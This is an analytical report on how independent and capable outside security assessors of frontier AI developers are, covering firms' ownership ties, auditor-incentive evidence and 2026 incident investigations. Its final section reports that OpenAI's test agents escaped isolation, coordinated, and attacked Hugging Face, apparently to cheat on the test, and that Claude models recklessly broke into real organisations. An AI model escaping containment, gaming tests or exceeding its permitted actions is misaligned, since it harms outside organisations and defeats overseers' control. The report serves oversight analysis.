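NCC Group is probably the best match on paper. Many of its roughly 2,000 employees test clients' security by breaking into their systems, and its Dutch subsidiary Fox-IT investigates actual intrusions. In 2011 Fox-IT examined the break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates verifying websites' identities, after someone used forged DigiNotar certificates to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. NCC also has unusual experience with AI systems. In 2025 it reviewed the sealed hardware on which Google runs some Gemini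 requests and a similar Meta system for WhatsApp, which gave it small commercial ties to both companies. A possible sale is the bigger worry. NCC said in July 2025 that it was considering selling its cybersecurity business, so a client should find out who owns the business now and what would happen to the contract after a sale.

BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, bought Detica in 2008. Its digital-intelligence division has around 5,000 people, though most of them build systems for governments rather than investigate intrusions. Its 2017 investigation with PwC is relevant to AI developers because it covered a Chinese group that had broken into companies that ran other firms' computers and used that access to reach those firms. Many BAE staff hold British security clearances, and an American developer might hesitate to give a list of its weaknesses to a company so close to a foreign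 government, even a friendly one. BAE's American subsidiary operates under a separate board to satisfy US security rules, but BAE's best-known work on state hackers came from the British side.

Sophos makes firewalls and antivirus software, and the investment firm Thoma Bravo has owned it since 2020. In October 2024, Sophos published an account of five years of attacks by Chinese groups on its firewalls. Its staff had secretly put monitoring code on devices the attackers used to develop their tools, which let Sophos watch them prepare new attacks. Acquiring Secureworks gave Sophos a research team that had followed state groups for well over a decade. Secureworks was among the first five firms at the top British level for incident response, but Sophos reported holding only the lower one, which it called by its old name, Level 2. If a developer uses Sophos products, Sophos would have the same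 difficulty as CrowdStrike has with Falcon.

Volexity is much smaller, probably with fewer than a hundred people, but it was the first to find several state hacking operations. It specialises in reading a computer's working memory, which can reveal malicious code that leaves no file on the disk. In 2024 it described how Russian military hackers broke into an organisation across the street from their target and used a computer there to join the target's Wi-Fi. A review of only the target's internet defences would have missed that route. Volexity could search a developer's network for intruders very well, but it would probably need another firm to try to steal the model weights as a test.

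Dragos could contribute to an assessment without leading it. It studies attacks on power stations, factories and other industrial sites, which use equipment similar to that in the cooling and electrical systems of a large data centre. A client should ask whether Dragos takes part in Anthropic's programme for power and water systems.

### Nationality, clearances and AI hardware

Three of these four possible leaders are British companies, which could complicate work at an American developer. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even inside the United States. An assessor may also want classified information about what attackers can do, which American agencies normally share only with cleared people at cleared firms. A client should settle both points before choosing, because an assessor who cannot see the technology or the intelligence can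 make much less use of its experience.

Fewer firms have experience with AI hardware than with espionage. NCSC requires Enhanced firms to collect records from Microsoft 365 and Amazon's cloud and to examine machines from Azure and Amazon. It does not require the same for Google's cloud, where Anthropic runs some of its models. Firms must be able to intercept traffic on networks of at least 10 gigabits a second, but links inside a modern AI training cluster often run at 400 or more. These gaps are not surprising, since the standard dates from December 2024 and covers ordinary organisations, but a firm can pass it without understanding a training cluster.

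The same standard bars a firm from insisting on its own tools if the client already has adequate ones. This rule is worth copying into any contract because it would limit an assessor's chance to turn the review into a sale.

### How mergers changed the owners

Of the first five firms in the British scheme, only Detica still has the same owner. The table lists the main deals behind the count, except Google's purchase of Mandiant.

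| Year | Buyer and firm | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | NCC Group bought Fox-IT | About €133 million |
| 2018 | F-Secure bought MWR | £80 million, plus possible later payments |
| 2020 | Accenture bought Context | £107 million |
| 2020 | Accenture bought Symantec's security services from Broadcom | Not published |
| 2020 | Palo Alto Networks bought Crypsis, now part of Unit 42 | $265 million |
| 2025 | Sophos bought Secureworks | $859 million |
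| 2025 | Arctic Wolf bought BlackBerry's security business, Cylance | $160 million, plus shares |

Only some of the deals reduced the supply of independent assessors. Fox-IT and Secureworks were bought by firms that are still on the list of independent firms, and Secureworks had previously belonged to Dell, a large supplier of AI servers. But Context and Crypsis were bought by companies that later made large deals with AI developers or their hosts.

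The American market has followed a similar course. In September 2016 CREST agreed to run the NSA's accreditation and named the first five members of its own US chapter: Gotham Digital Science, MWR, Nettitude, Stroz Friedberg and Trustwave. All five have since changed hands or become part of another group. LevelBlue, a security company that came out of AT&T, took over Trustwave and Stroz Friedberg in 2025. Gotham already belonged to Stroz Friedberg, so three of the five now have the same owner.

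People who leave the big firms and government agencies start new firms, but these often attract a buyer or an investor with ties of its own. Chris Krebs, who led the US government's cybersecurity agency, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, founded a consultancy in early 2021. The security company SentinelOne bought it less than three years later. Veterans of Israeli military intelligence founded Sygnia, which investigates state intrusions, and Singapore's state investment company Temasek bought it in 2018. Temasek reportedly invested in Anthropic in February 2026, which would give Sygnia a tie to Anthropic through an owner that most clients would not think to check.

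### Whether independent assessors are really scarce

One can reasonably argue that people exaggerate the shortage. BSI's list has more than doubled since 2020. A small team can be better than a large one, as Volexity has shown, and skilled people take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Governments also have their own teams. A client needs only one good assessor, or two if it wants a second opinion, so 32 should be enough.

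If the six companies in the White House accord each wanted a lead assessor for espionage and a second firm to check the work, they would need 12 appointments. The four firms that could lead could probably handle three each over a year, though Volexity might struggle. They could not do all 12 in one month, and a serious wave of state hacking would keep the same people busy elsewhere.

Only six of the 15 later additions to the German list have clear public records on state groups. They are CrowdStrike, Talos, Sophos, Trend Micro, BlackBerry and NVISO, and the first two have the ties already described. Most of the others are IT service companies or general responders. Britain also increased its supply, partly by lowering the requirement. NCSC's *CIR Standard Level* explains that the second level asks for more widely attainable experience. That level suits a hospital with a ransomware problem,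 but it does not produce more people who can recognise a foreign intelligence service.

Investigators moving to independent firms may help less than it might seem. An investigator who leaves Mandiant keeps years of judgement but loses access to Google's case files and incoming data from customers' machines. The investigator may also still own Google shares from the old job, so the new firm could look independent while its lead assessor has a financial stake in Gemini and Anthropic. A client should ask about the personal holdings of the people who will write the report.

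### How the count changes with the rules

The count of 32 applies to a client who wants one firm that could review any frontier developer. More firms may qualify to review a single developer. None of the five firms excluded for large commercial ties has announced a comparable deal with SpaceX, so 37 firms would remain for a review of that company. Mandiant and Talos would remain excluded unless Google and Cisco had sold any SpaceX shares they held.

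A stricter rule, excluding any firm with a public deal with a developer or its cloud host, would cut the number sharply. It would exclude NCC for its reviews for Google and Meta, BAE for an agreement with Microsoft on cloud services for defence, and Sophos and Trend Micro for selling through Amazon's marketplace. Volexity might remain, along with some of the smaller European firms. Many of those smaller firms have no public record of investigating a state, so a client who applied the rule would mostly be choosing among less experienced firms.

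The choice of list affects the count almost as much. BSI's *List of certified IT security service Providers in the scope Incident Handling* covers a separate German certificate and names only four firms: secunet, HiSolutions, TÜV TRUST IT and Deutsche Telekom Security. The certificate dates shown for secunet and HiSolutions have passed, so unless they have renewed, a count based on this list would start with two firms.

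## Judging whether a tie would distort the findings

Any rule that excludes firms with ties also excludes some of the people who know state hackers best. Before ruling out Mandiant or CrowdStrike, a client should therefore ask whether the tie would change what the firm reported. Nobody has publicly shown that an assessor altered a report on an AI developer because of a tie. The best evidence comes from other settings, mainly an experiment with pollution auditors in India and a US government review of a break-in at Microsoft.

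### Five ways a tie could act

A partnership could make a report too lenient without anyone lying. Suppose CrowdStrike tested Anthropic, and its red team reached a server from which an engineer could copy Claude's weights. In the draft, the testers call this a critical failure. Someone who manages the partnership points out that they began with a staff password, so they change "critical" to "serious" in the final version and add that an attacker would first need inside access. Both versions are accurate, but an insurer would probably charge less after reading the second. A firm could also be lenient before the work starts, for example by agreeing to three weeks of testing when six would be reasonable.

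A competitor could be too harsh by assuming too strong an attacker. If Mandiant assumed that a foreign intelligence service already had a spy among OpenAI's administrators and two years to work, OpenAI would almost certainly fail, as nearly any company would. Some states could manage this, so the assumption isn't absurd, but it would be unfair if Mandiant assumed a weaker attacker when reviewing Google's own models.

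An assessor could also avoid examining its owner's cloud. Microsoft might skip Azure when reviewing OpenAI, and a Mandiant report on Anthropic might cover laptops and passwords in detail but Google's data centres only briefly.

Leakage hurts the developer more than the reader of the report. A Mandiant consultant who spent two months studying how OpenAI spreads a model across its machines might move the next year to a Google team that designs computing clusters for Gemini. Even without copying any files, the consultant could save Google months by remembering which designs OpenAI had tried and abandoned.

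Fearing such a leak, OpenAI might let the consultants read its policies and interview managers, but withhold the network diagrams and forbid tests on the training cluster. The consultants would then have to guess how secure its systems are. They might trust a policy that nobody follows, or assume the worst about a system that OpenAI guards well.

A reader of the finished report could notice some of these problems but not others.

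| Problem | Clue in the report | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards a partner | Ratings milder than the evidence beside them, or a test that stopped early for no stated reason | Anyone with the drafts and test records |
| Harshness towards a competitor | An attacker with an unusual head start | The developer |
| Silence about the owner's cloud | A place that holds the weights but has no test results | Anyone with a full list of those places |
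| Leakage of secrets | None | The assessor's owner, if its access records show anything |
| Refused access | Conclusions that cite documents and interviews but no tests | The assessor and the developer |

Leniency is probably the biggest danger for an insurer or a government, because nobody who knows about it has a reason to complain. A developer will object to an unfairly harsh report and explain why, but it will keep quiet about an unfairly mild one, and it may be the only party besides the threat-intelligence firm that has seen the evidence.

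### The argument for trusting a competitor's subsidiary

One can argue that Mandiant, though owned by Google, would judge OpenAI fairly. Mandiant needs its reputation to win work, and its investigators take pride in getting things right. A contract can forbid them to share what they learn, and other experts can check what they find. Mandiant's decision to clear Snowflake, whose product competes with Google's, fits this view.

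How well reputation deters a firm from softening a report depends partly on how much money is at stake. A firm that cared only about money would soften a report when the gain was larger than the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose a harsh public report by Mandiant would cut Anthropic's value by 1%, reducing the value of Google's stake in Anthropic by about $1.5 billion. Google paid $5.4 billion for Mandiant. Even if exposure destroyed that entire value, Google would gain on average from softening the report whenever the chance of exposure was below about 28%.

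This calculation leaves out the damage to the rest of Google, which could be much greater. It also ignores the difference between Google's interests and those of Mandiant's consultants, who would receive none of the $1.5 billion and could lose their careers. Somebody at Google would therefore have to pressure the consultants and trust them not to tell a journalist.

The chance of exposure is probably low, though. For a missed weakness to embarrass the assessor, a state has to use it, somebody has to notice the theft, investigators have to trace the theft to that weakness, and outsiders have to learn that the assessor missed it. If each step had a 50% chance given the one before it, exposure would follow about 6% of the time. Even that may be too high, since most of the top-tier state attacks that RAND's experts knew of had never become public.

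Reputation is an even weaker check when assessments are confidential. Mandiant is famous for published investigations, which other researchers have been able to criticise for years. A client can't infer much from them about assessments that only a board and its insurer will read. An honest assessor may also get little reward, because if it warns of a weakness and no theft comes to light, it may look alarmist.

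It also matters whose good opinion the firm needs. An insurer wants an accurate assessor, but a developer that chooses and pays the assessor may prefer a lenient one. Finance offers some evidence of this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

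Professional pride does protect against crude pressure. People who have tracked Russian hackers for years would be reluctant to sign a report they thought was false, and many could quickly find another job. But salespeople and lawyers may set the scope before the investigators arrive, so even excellent work can end up examining the wrong systems. Pride also can't correct a bias that people don't notice in themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

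A confidentiality contract can forbid Mandiant to pass files to the Gemini team, and OpenAI could demand records of who opened them. But a consultant could still remember a clever design. If Google later built something similar, OpenAI would struggle to prove where the idea came from, because good engineers often reach the same solution independently. Contracts also don't prevent leniency, and they may help to hide it by stopping the assessor's staff from talking.

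Other experts can check some findings more conclusively than others. If Mandiant reports that it copied a test file from OpenAI's most protected server and lists the steps, OpenAI can quickly repeat them. If Mandiant reports that it found no way in, a second team's failure to find one would add some confidence but would not prove the server is secure, because both teams might have missed the same vulnerability.

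A client can more readily accept a competitor's demonstration of a weakness than any assessor's assurance that the defences are sound. A mild report from a competitor is easier to believe than a harsh one, but it may be mild only because the developer showed the assessor very little.

### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on outside auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly report from an auditor who measures their emissions in three seasons. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, much as OpenAI would choose and pay a security firm.

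Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. Even so, Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements, because factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.

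The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
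- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the second measurements.

To calculate the bonus, the researchers took, for each pollutant, the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's and divided it by that pollutant's normal variation. They averaged the results for water, did the same for air, and then averaged the two scores. A score of zero meant a perfect match. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

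Under the old system, auditors often filed false reports. For soot and other airborne particles, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges' second measurements put 59% of plants above it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements. The new system reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

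In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell at those plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the normal spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They faced the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation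 but often did so, or threatened to, when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised when the bonuses started. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

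### What carries over to security

The same Gujarat audit firms reported differently when someone other than the company being audited chose, paid and checked them. This is a reason to worry less about whether a security firm's staff are honest and more about who can reward or punish the firm. If OpenAI picked NCC Group or Volexity, paid its fee and might hire it again, the firm would face much the same temptation as the Gujarat auditors did under the old system, even without an ownership tie.

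A low audit price is also a warning sign. A client can estimate how many people and weeks a serious attempt to steal the weights would take, then compare the cost with the assessor's fee. If the fee would cover only a fifth of the work, the assessor probably plans to skip something, regardless of who owns the assessor.

The comparison is weaker for ownership ties. Factories in Gujarat could pressure auditors because they hired and paid them, but the experiment did not test what happens when an auditor belongs to a factory's owner or competitor. Paying Mandiant from a central fund would make it less afraid of losing a client, but its consultants would still work for Google. Random assignment could make matters worse if it sent a Google subsidiary into OpenAI's training network.

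The second measurements are the hardest part to copy. A factory's emissions vary, but two teams with the same equipment can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. No instrument measures whether a state could steal a model. A second security team could check narrow facts, such as whether former employees can still log in, but it could not check the first team's overall judgement in the same way. Even the narrow facts might change if the developer fixes problems before the second visit.

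The researchers could also see the suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit because they had data from hundreds of factories. With only half a dozen frontier developers, no such pattern would be visible. Better reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the worst plants. Nobody has comparable power over a developer that falls short of SL4, and the White House accord is voluntary, so an accurate report might change less at OpenAI than it did at a textile factory.

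### The US government's review of Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group forged logins with a signing key it had obtained, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a login is genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but had not. The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed records that came only with a more expensive licence.

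President Biden ordered the creation of the US Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to learn lessons from major incidents, and it brought together federal officials and private experts. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The investigation is the closest precedent in security for the problem with AI developers, because many cloud security experts work for Microsoft's competitors.

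The Board's chair, Robert Silvers, explained its rules in a podcast interview, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024). Seven seats went to people from outside the government, who served as individuals and could not tell their employers what they learned. Every member had to disclose all assets, shares and sources of income, and government ethics lawyers checked for conflicts before each review.

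Heather Adkins, a senior security engineer at Google and the Board's deputy chair, stood aside because Google competes with Microsoft. The rules already barred her from telling Google what the Board learned, so the Board evidently did not think confidentiality alone was enough. Silvers said that "a handful" of other members had also stood aside. Two founding members, Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 and Katie Moussouris, who had once worked at Microsoft, are not on the Board's list of participants, which does not include reasons for absences.

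Twelve members completed the review, eight of them federal officials. Dmitri Alperovitch replaced Adkins as deputy chair. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software, but left it in 2020. The Board's report lists only his post at a think tank. The public could not tell from this whether he still owned CrowdStrike shares, and had to trust the ethics lawyers. Having many officials made it easier for the Board to do without conflicted members. This is much harder for a client choosing among four possible lead assessors.

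Microsoft's competitors Google, Mandiant, Amazon and CrowdStrike were still among the 20 organisations that briefed the Board, which reached its harsh conclusion partly because other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Those companies had an obvious reason to describe their own security favourably. But the most damaging facts, including the old key that still worked and Microsoft's failure to notice the intrusion, came from Microsoft itself or from its customer. According to Silvers, Microsoft also agreed to carry out every recommendation, so the competitors' evidence probably did not decide the outcome.

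The case also offers the closest thing to direct evidence of a company staying silent about its own cloud. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced that it had probably found how the hackers got the key. By November it had admitted to the Board that this statement was inaccurate, but it did not correct it publicly until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. For about four months, customers could believe that Microsoft had found and closed the hole, while Microsoft knew it had not established the cause. Microsoft employs some of the world's best investigators, but their skill did not prevent this. The Board's report does not show that the investigators themselves wanted to leave the statement uncorrected.

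The Board depended on cooperation because it had no power to compel evidence. Microsoft cooperated fully, but some companies in an earlier review had refused. Silvers wanted Congress to give the Board a limited power to compel evidence, with only the federal members voting on its use. A private assessor can't compel evidence either, so a developer's refusal could leave a gap in the assessor's report.

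### How Google used the report

Google used the Board's findings to sell its own products about seven weeks after they appeared. On 20 May 2024, Manfra and Snyder (2024), in *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches*, revealed that Google had given the Board unpublished details of its own experience with the same hackers. They also offered US public bodies favourable prices on Google Workspace, which competes with Microsoft's email and office software. Dark Reading's *Google Pitches Workspace as Microsoft Email Alternative, Citing CSRB Report* (2024) adds that Google also offered special prices on Mandiant's incident response to organisations that switched.

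Google repeated the message to government agencies nine days later in *Transform Your Agency's Security Posture with a New Offer from Workspace* (Sinha and Houlihan, 2024). Other competitors had also been using the report to criticise Microsoft, according to Axios' *Google tries to win over Microsoft's government cyber business* (2024).

None of this means that Google influenced the Board's conclusions. Its employee had stood aside, and a company may quote a public report in its advertising. But Google and Mandiant had both been witnesses, and both gained a sales opportunity from the report. OpenAI would have good reason to expect competitors to use a harsh public assessment against it in the same way, even if none of them had helped to write it. It might therefore restrict what an assessor could see or publish.

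### The Board's dismissal in 2025

The new Trump administration dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) quotes the memo, which ended all memberships of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees and referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Because it applied to every committee, the memo is not evidence that anyone was punishing the Board for a particular finding.

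At the time, the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American phone companies. On 29 January, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published a letter warning that the dismissals had significantly affected this work. According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), the review was still at an early stage, and Moussouris expected that any new members would have to start almost from scratch.

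The Board's rules protected it fairly well from its members' employers but not from a change of government. Silvers had seen the risk and asked Congress to establish the Board in law. Lawmakers have since proposed new bodies. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in September that Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. A bipartisan bill in November would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A client who needs an assessment this winter can't rely on either body.

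### CrowdStrike's findings about AI-driven hacking

In a recent report, CrowdStrike seems to have published awkward facts about a partner. On 21 October 2026 it described four hacking groups that had used AI agents to make decisions and carry out commands during attacks. The hackers reportedly used models made by Anthropic, with which CrowdStrike had announced a sales deal seven weeks earlier. Geller (2026) reported in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that two of the groups had sophisticated software for connecting a model to other tools. The other two had only simple software but still broke into "numerous organizations".

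If CrowdStrike named Anthropic's models, that would be evidence against the idea that a commercial tie makes a firm hide everything its partner might dislike. A client relying on this case should check how prominently CrowdStrike's original report names them. A mention in a technical appendix would be weaker evidence than one in the opening summary.

Even a prominent mention would have done Anthropic little harm, because the company had already disclosed similar misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, described operations by hackers and others who had tried to use Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) reported that one of the groups was linked to Russia and had targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations.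 Martin also noted that Anthropic gave no overall figures for misuse. Publishing an estimate of the total would have tested CrowdStrike's independence more than publishing a few more examples.

CrowdStrike also had a commercial reason to publish. It warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the next 12 months, and it sells protection against them. Reporting that hackers misuse Claude can help it sell Falcon, including through Anthropic's own marketplace. It would be much more awkward for both companies if CrowdStrike copied Claude's weights in a test without Anthropic noticing, and the October report is weak evidence of whether CrowdStrike would publish that result.

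## What the outside investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during hacking tests. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike for the security side, and asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the models had behaved. Anthropic turned to METR. Because the intruders were the companies' own models, these cases are poor tests of how well the companies would resist an attack by a state. But they show which outsiders developers call after a serious incident, and what those outsiders are allowed to see and publish.

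### How OpenAI divided the work

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. About 1,200 agents running on these models found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

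In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike had been helping since the early days to "validate our understanding" of what the models did in OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and to others. It said METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour and publish their terms, scope and findings. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI added that CrowdStrike and other advisers had helped identify improvements in technology, policies and procedures.

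METR and Redwood published their own report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which sets out their terms in unusual detail. CrowdStrike's terms are mostly unknown.

| | CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Check OpenAI's account of the incident and help improve its security | Answer seven agreed questions, mostly about the models' behaviour |
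| Access | Not published | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 records of agents' work, conversations with nine researchers |
| Payment | Not published, but OpenAI presumably paid | No fee, but about $400,000 of free credits for using OpenAI's models |
| Publication | Apparently no report of its own | A 91-page report |
| OpenAI's control over the text | Not published | OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public |

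Validating a company's findings is a narrower job than investigating, because the company has already decided what happened and the outsider checks whether the evidence supports it. CrowdStrike may have done much more than that, but OpenAI did not specify in its description of the job which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any. Readers can take reassurance from CrowdStrike's involvement, but they have no opinion from the firm to examine.

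Incident responders usually report privately to the client, who decides what to release, so CrowdStrike's silence isn't evidence that OpenAI pressured it. Responders do sometimes publish, as Mandiant did about Snowflake, but CrowdStrike may never have asked for that right. METR and Redwood had agreed at the outset that they could describe their scope and terms. The difference in openness may therefore come more from the two contracts than from the investigators' independence.

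The ties are still uncomfortable because OpenAI was already a member of CrowdStrike's Project QuiltWorks when it engaged the firm, and the two companies announced their deal on OpenAI's coding agent a week after the technical report came out. They were presumably negotiating that deal while CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's account of its worst security incident. A client using CrowdStrike's work as evidence about OpenAI would need to see the original report and ask whether the same managers handled the review and the deal.

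### What the reviewers could and could not examine

OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune (2026) gave a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence the reviewers examined dates from those days. OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. But agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date, and the reviewers could not investigate those compromises.

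The later period may interest someone worried about espionage more, because it might show how far an intruder could spread inside OpenAI. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims. CrowdStrike may have examined some of these subjects, but if so, the public has only OpenAI's summary.

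Even within the agreed scope, the reviewers' understanding depended on what OpenAI gave them. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this sample was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit. The broader set changed the report substantially. For example, the reviewers had previously mistaken the name of one of the main organisers among the agents for a stage in a project.

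The investigators also tested whether the broader set of records was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the set covered a little over 90% of the activity because some records had gaps. A security assessor could use the same method by choosing events at random from one set of logs and looking for them in another, although this would not detect an intruder who had altered both.

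OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but, to its credit, invited the reviewers back twice when they found problems. However, the reviewers could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using, and they had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

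The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the reviewers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI, the company under review. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that it made errors they took some time to notice. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

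### The free credits and the reviewers' own warning

METR's policy is to refuse payment from a developer for an independent assessment but to accept free use of the developer's models. The reviewers estimate that they used $400,000 worth. These credits are a weaker inducement than a fee of the same size because they cannot pay salaries, and they probably cost OpenAI less than their list price to provide. They matter more as a form of control, because the reviewers could not have finished in the time available without them, and OpenAI limited how fast they could use the models. OpenAI raised that limit tenfold between the first visit and the last, at the reviewers' request. A less helpful company could have slowed the work by leaving the limit unchanged.

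In their warning, though, the reviewers discussed AI companies' goodwill and did not mention the credits. Wijk and colleagues explained in a footnote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with these companies. They knew while drafting that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and acknowledged that this affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

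Few assessors admit this so plainly, and the admission makes the report easier to trust. An ordinary declaration of interests would miss the problem. As far as anyone knows, METR has no shares in OpenAI, no cloud business and no joint product with it, so it looks completely independent on paper. But METR can't do its job without access from developers, and any of them can withdraw it. CrowdStrike has a similar worry about losing early access to restricted models, in addition to its commercial concerns.

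OpenAI's influence on the text was modest, as far as a reader can tell. The reviewers' private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they said so. That statement covers only missing facts, so readers can't judge from it how much sharper the first draft was.

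### Anthropic's search and the batch it missed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations in three incidents across 141,006 test runs. The models had been told to attack fictional targets on machines without internet access, but the machines, which belonged to the security firm Irregular, were connected by mistake.

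Anthropic's first search missed a batch of records that contained a fourth incident, from January. Its staff found the batch in August while collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR's involvement thus led to the discovery of a new incident before its investigation started, because Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of evidence for an outsider.

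Failures this rare are easy to miss. The first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An assessor who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Finding nothing in a small sample of logs is equally weak evidence that no intruder has been present.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed. To its credit, Anthropic itself published both the missed batch and the correction, but anyone who relied on the July account would have had the wrong number of incidents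 and too mild an explanation.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins when they happened. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest incident then under discussion had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

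### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's was. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents yet, so it is too early to know how well these terms worked.

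METR's other recent work for Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they had little secret evidence of their own for the company to remove.

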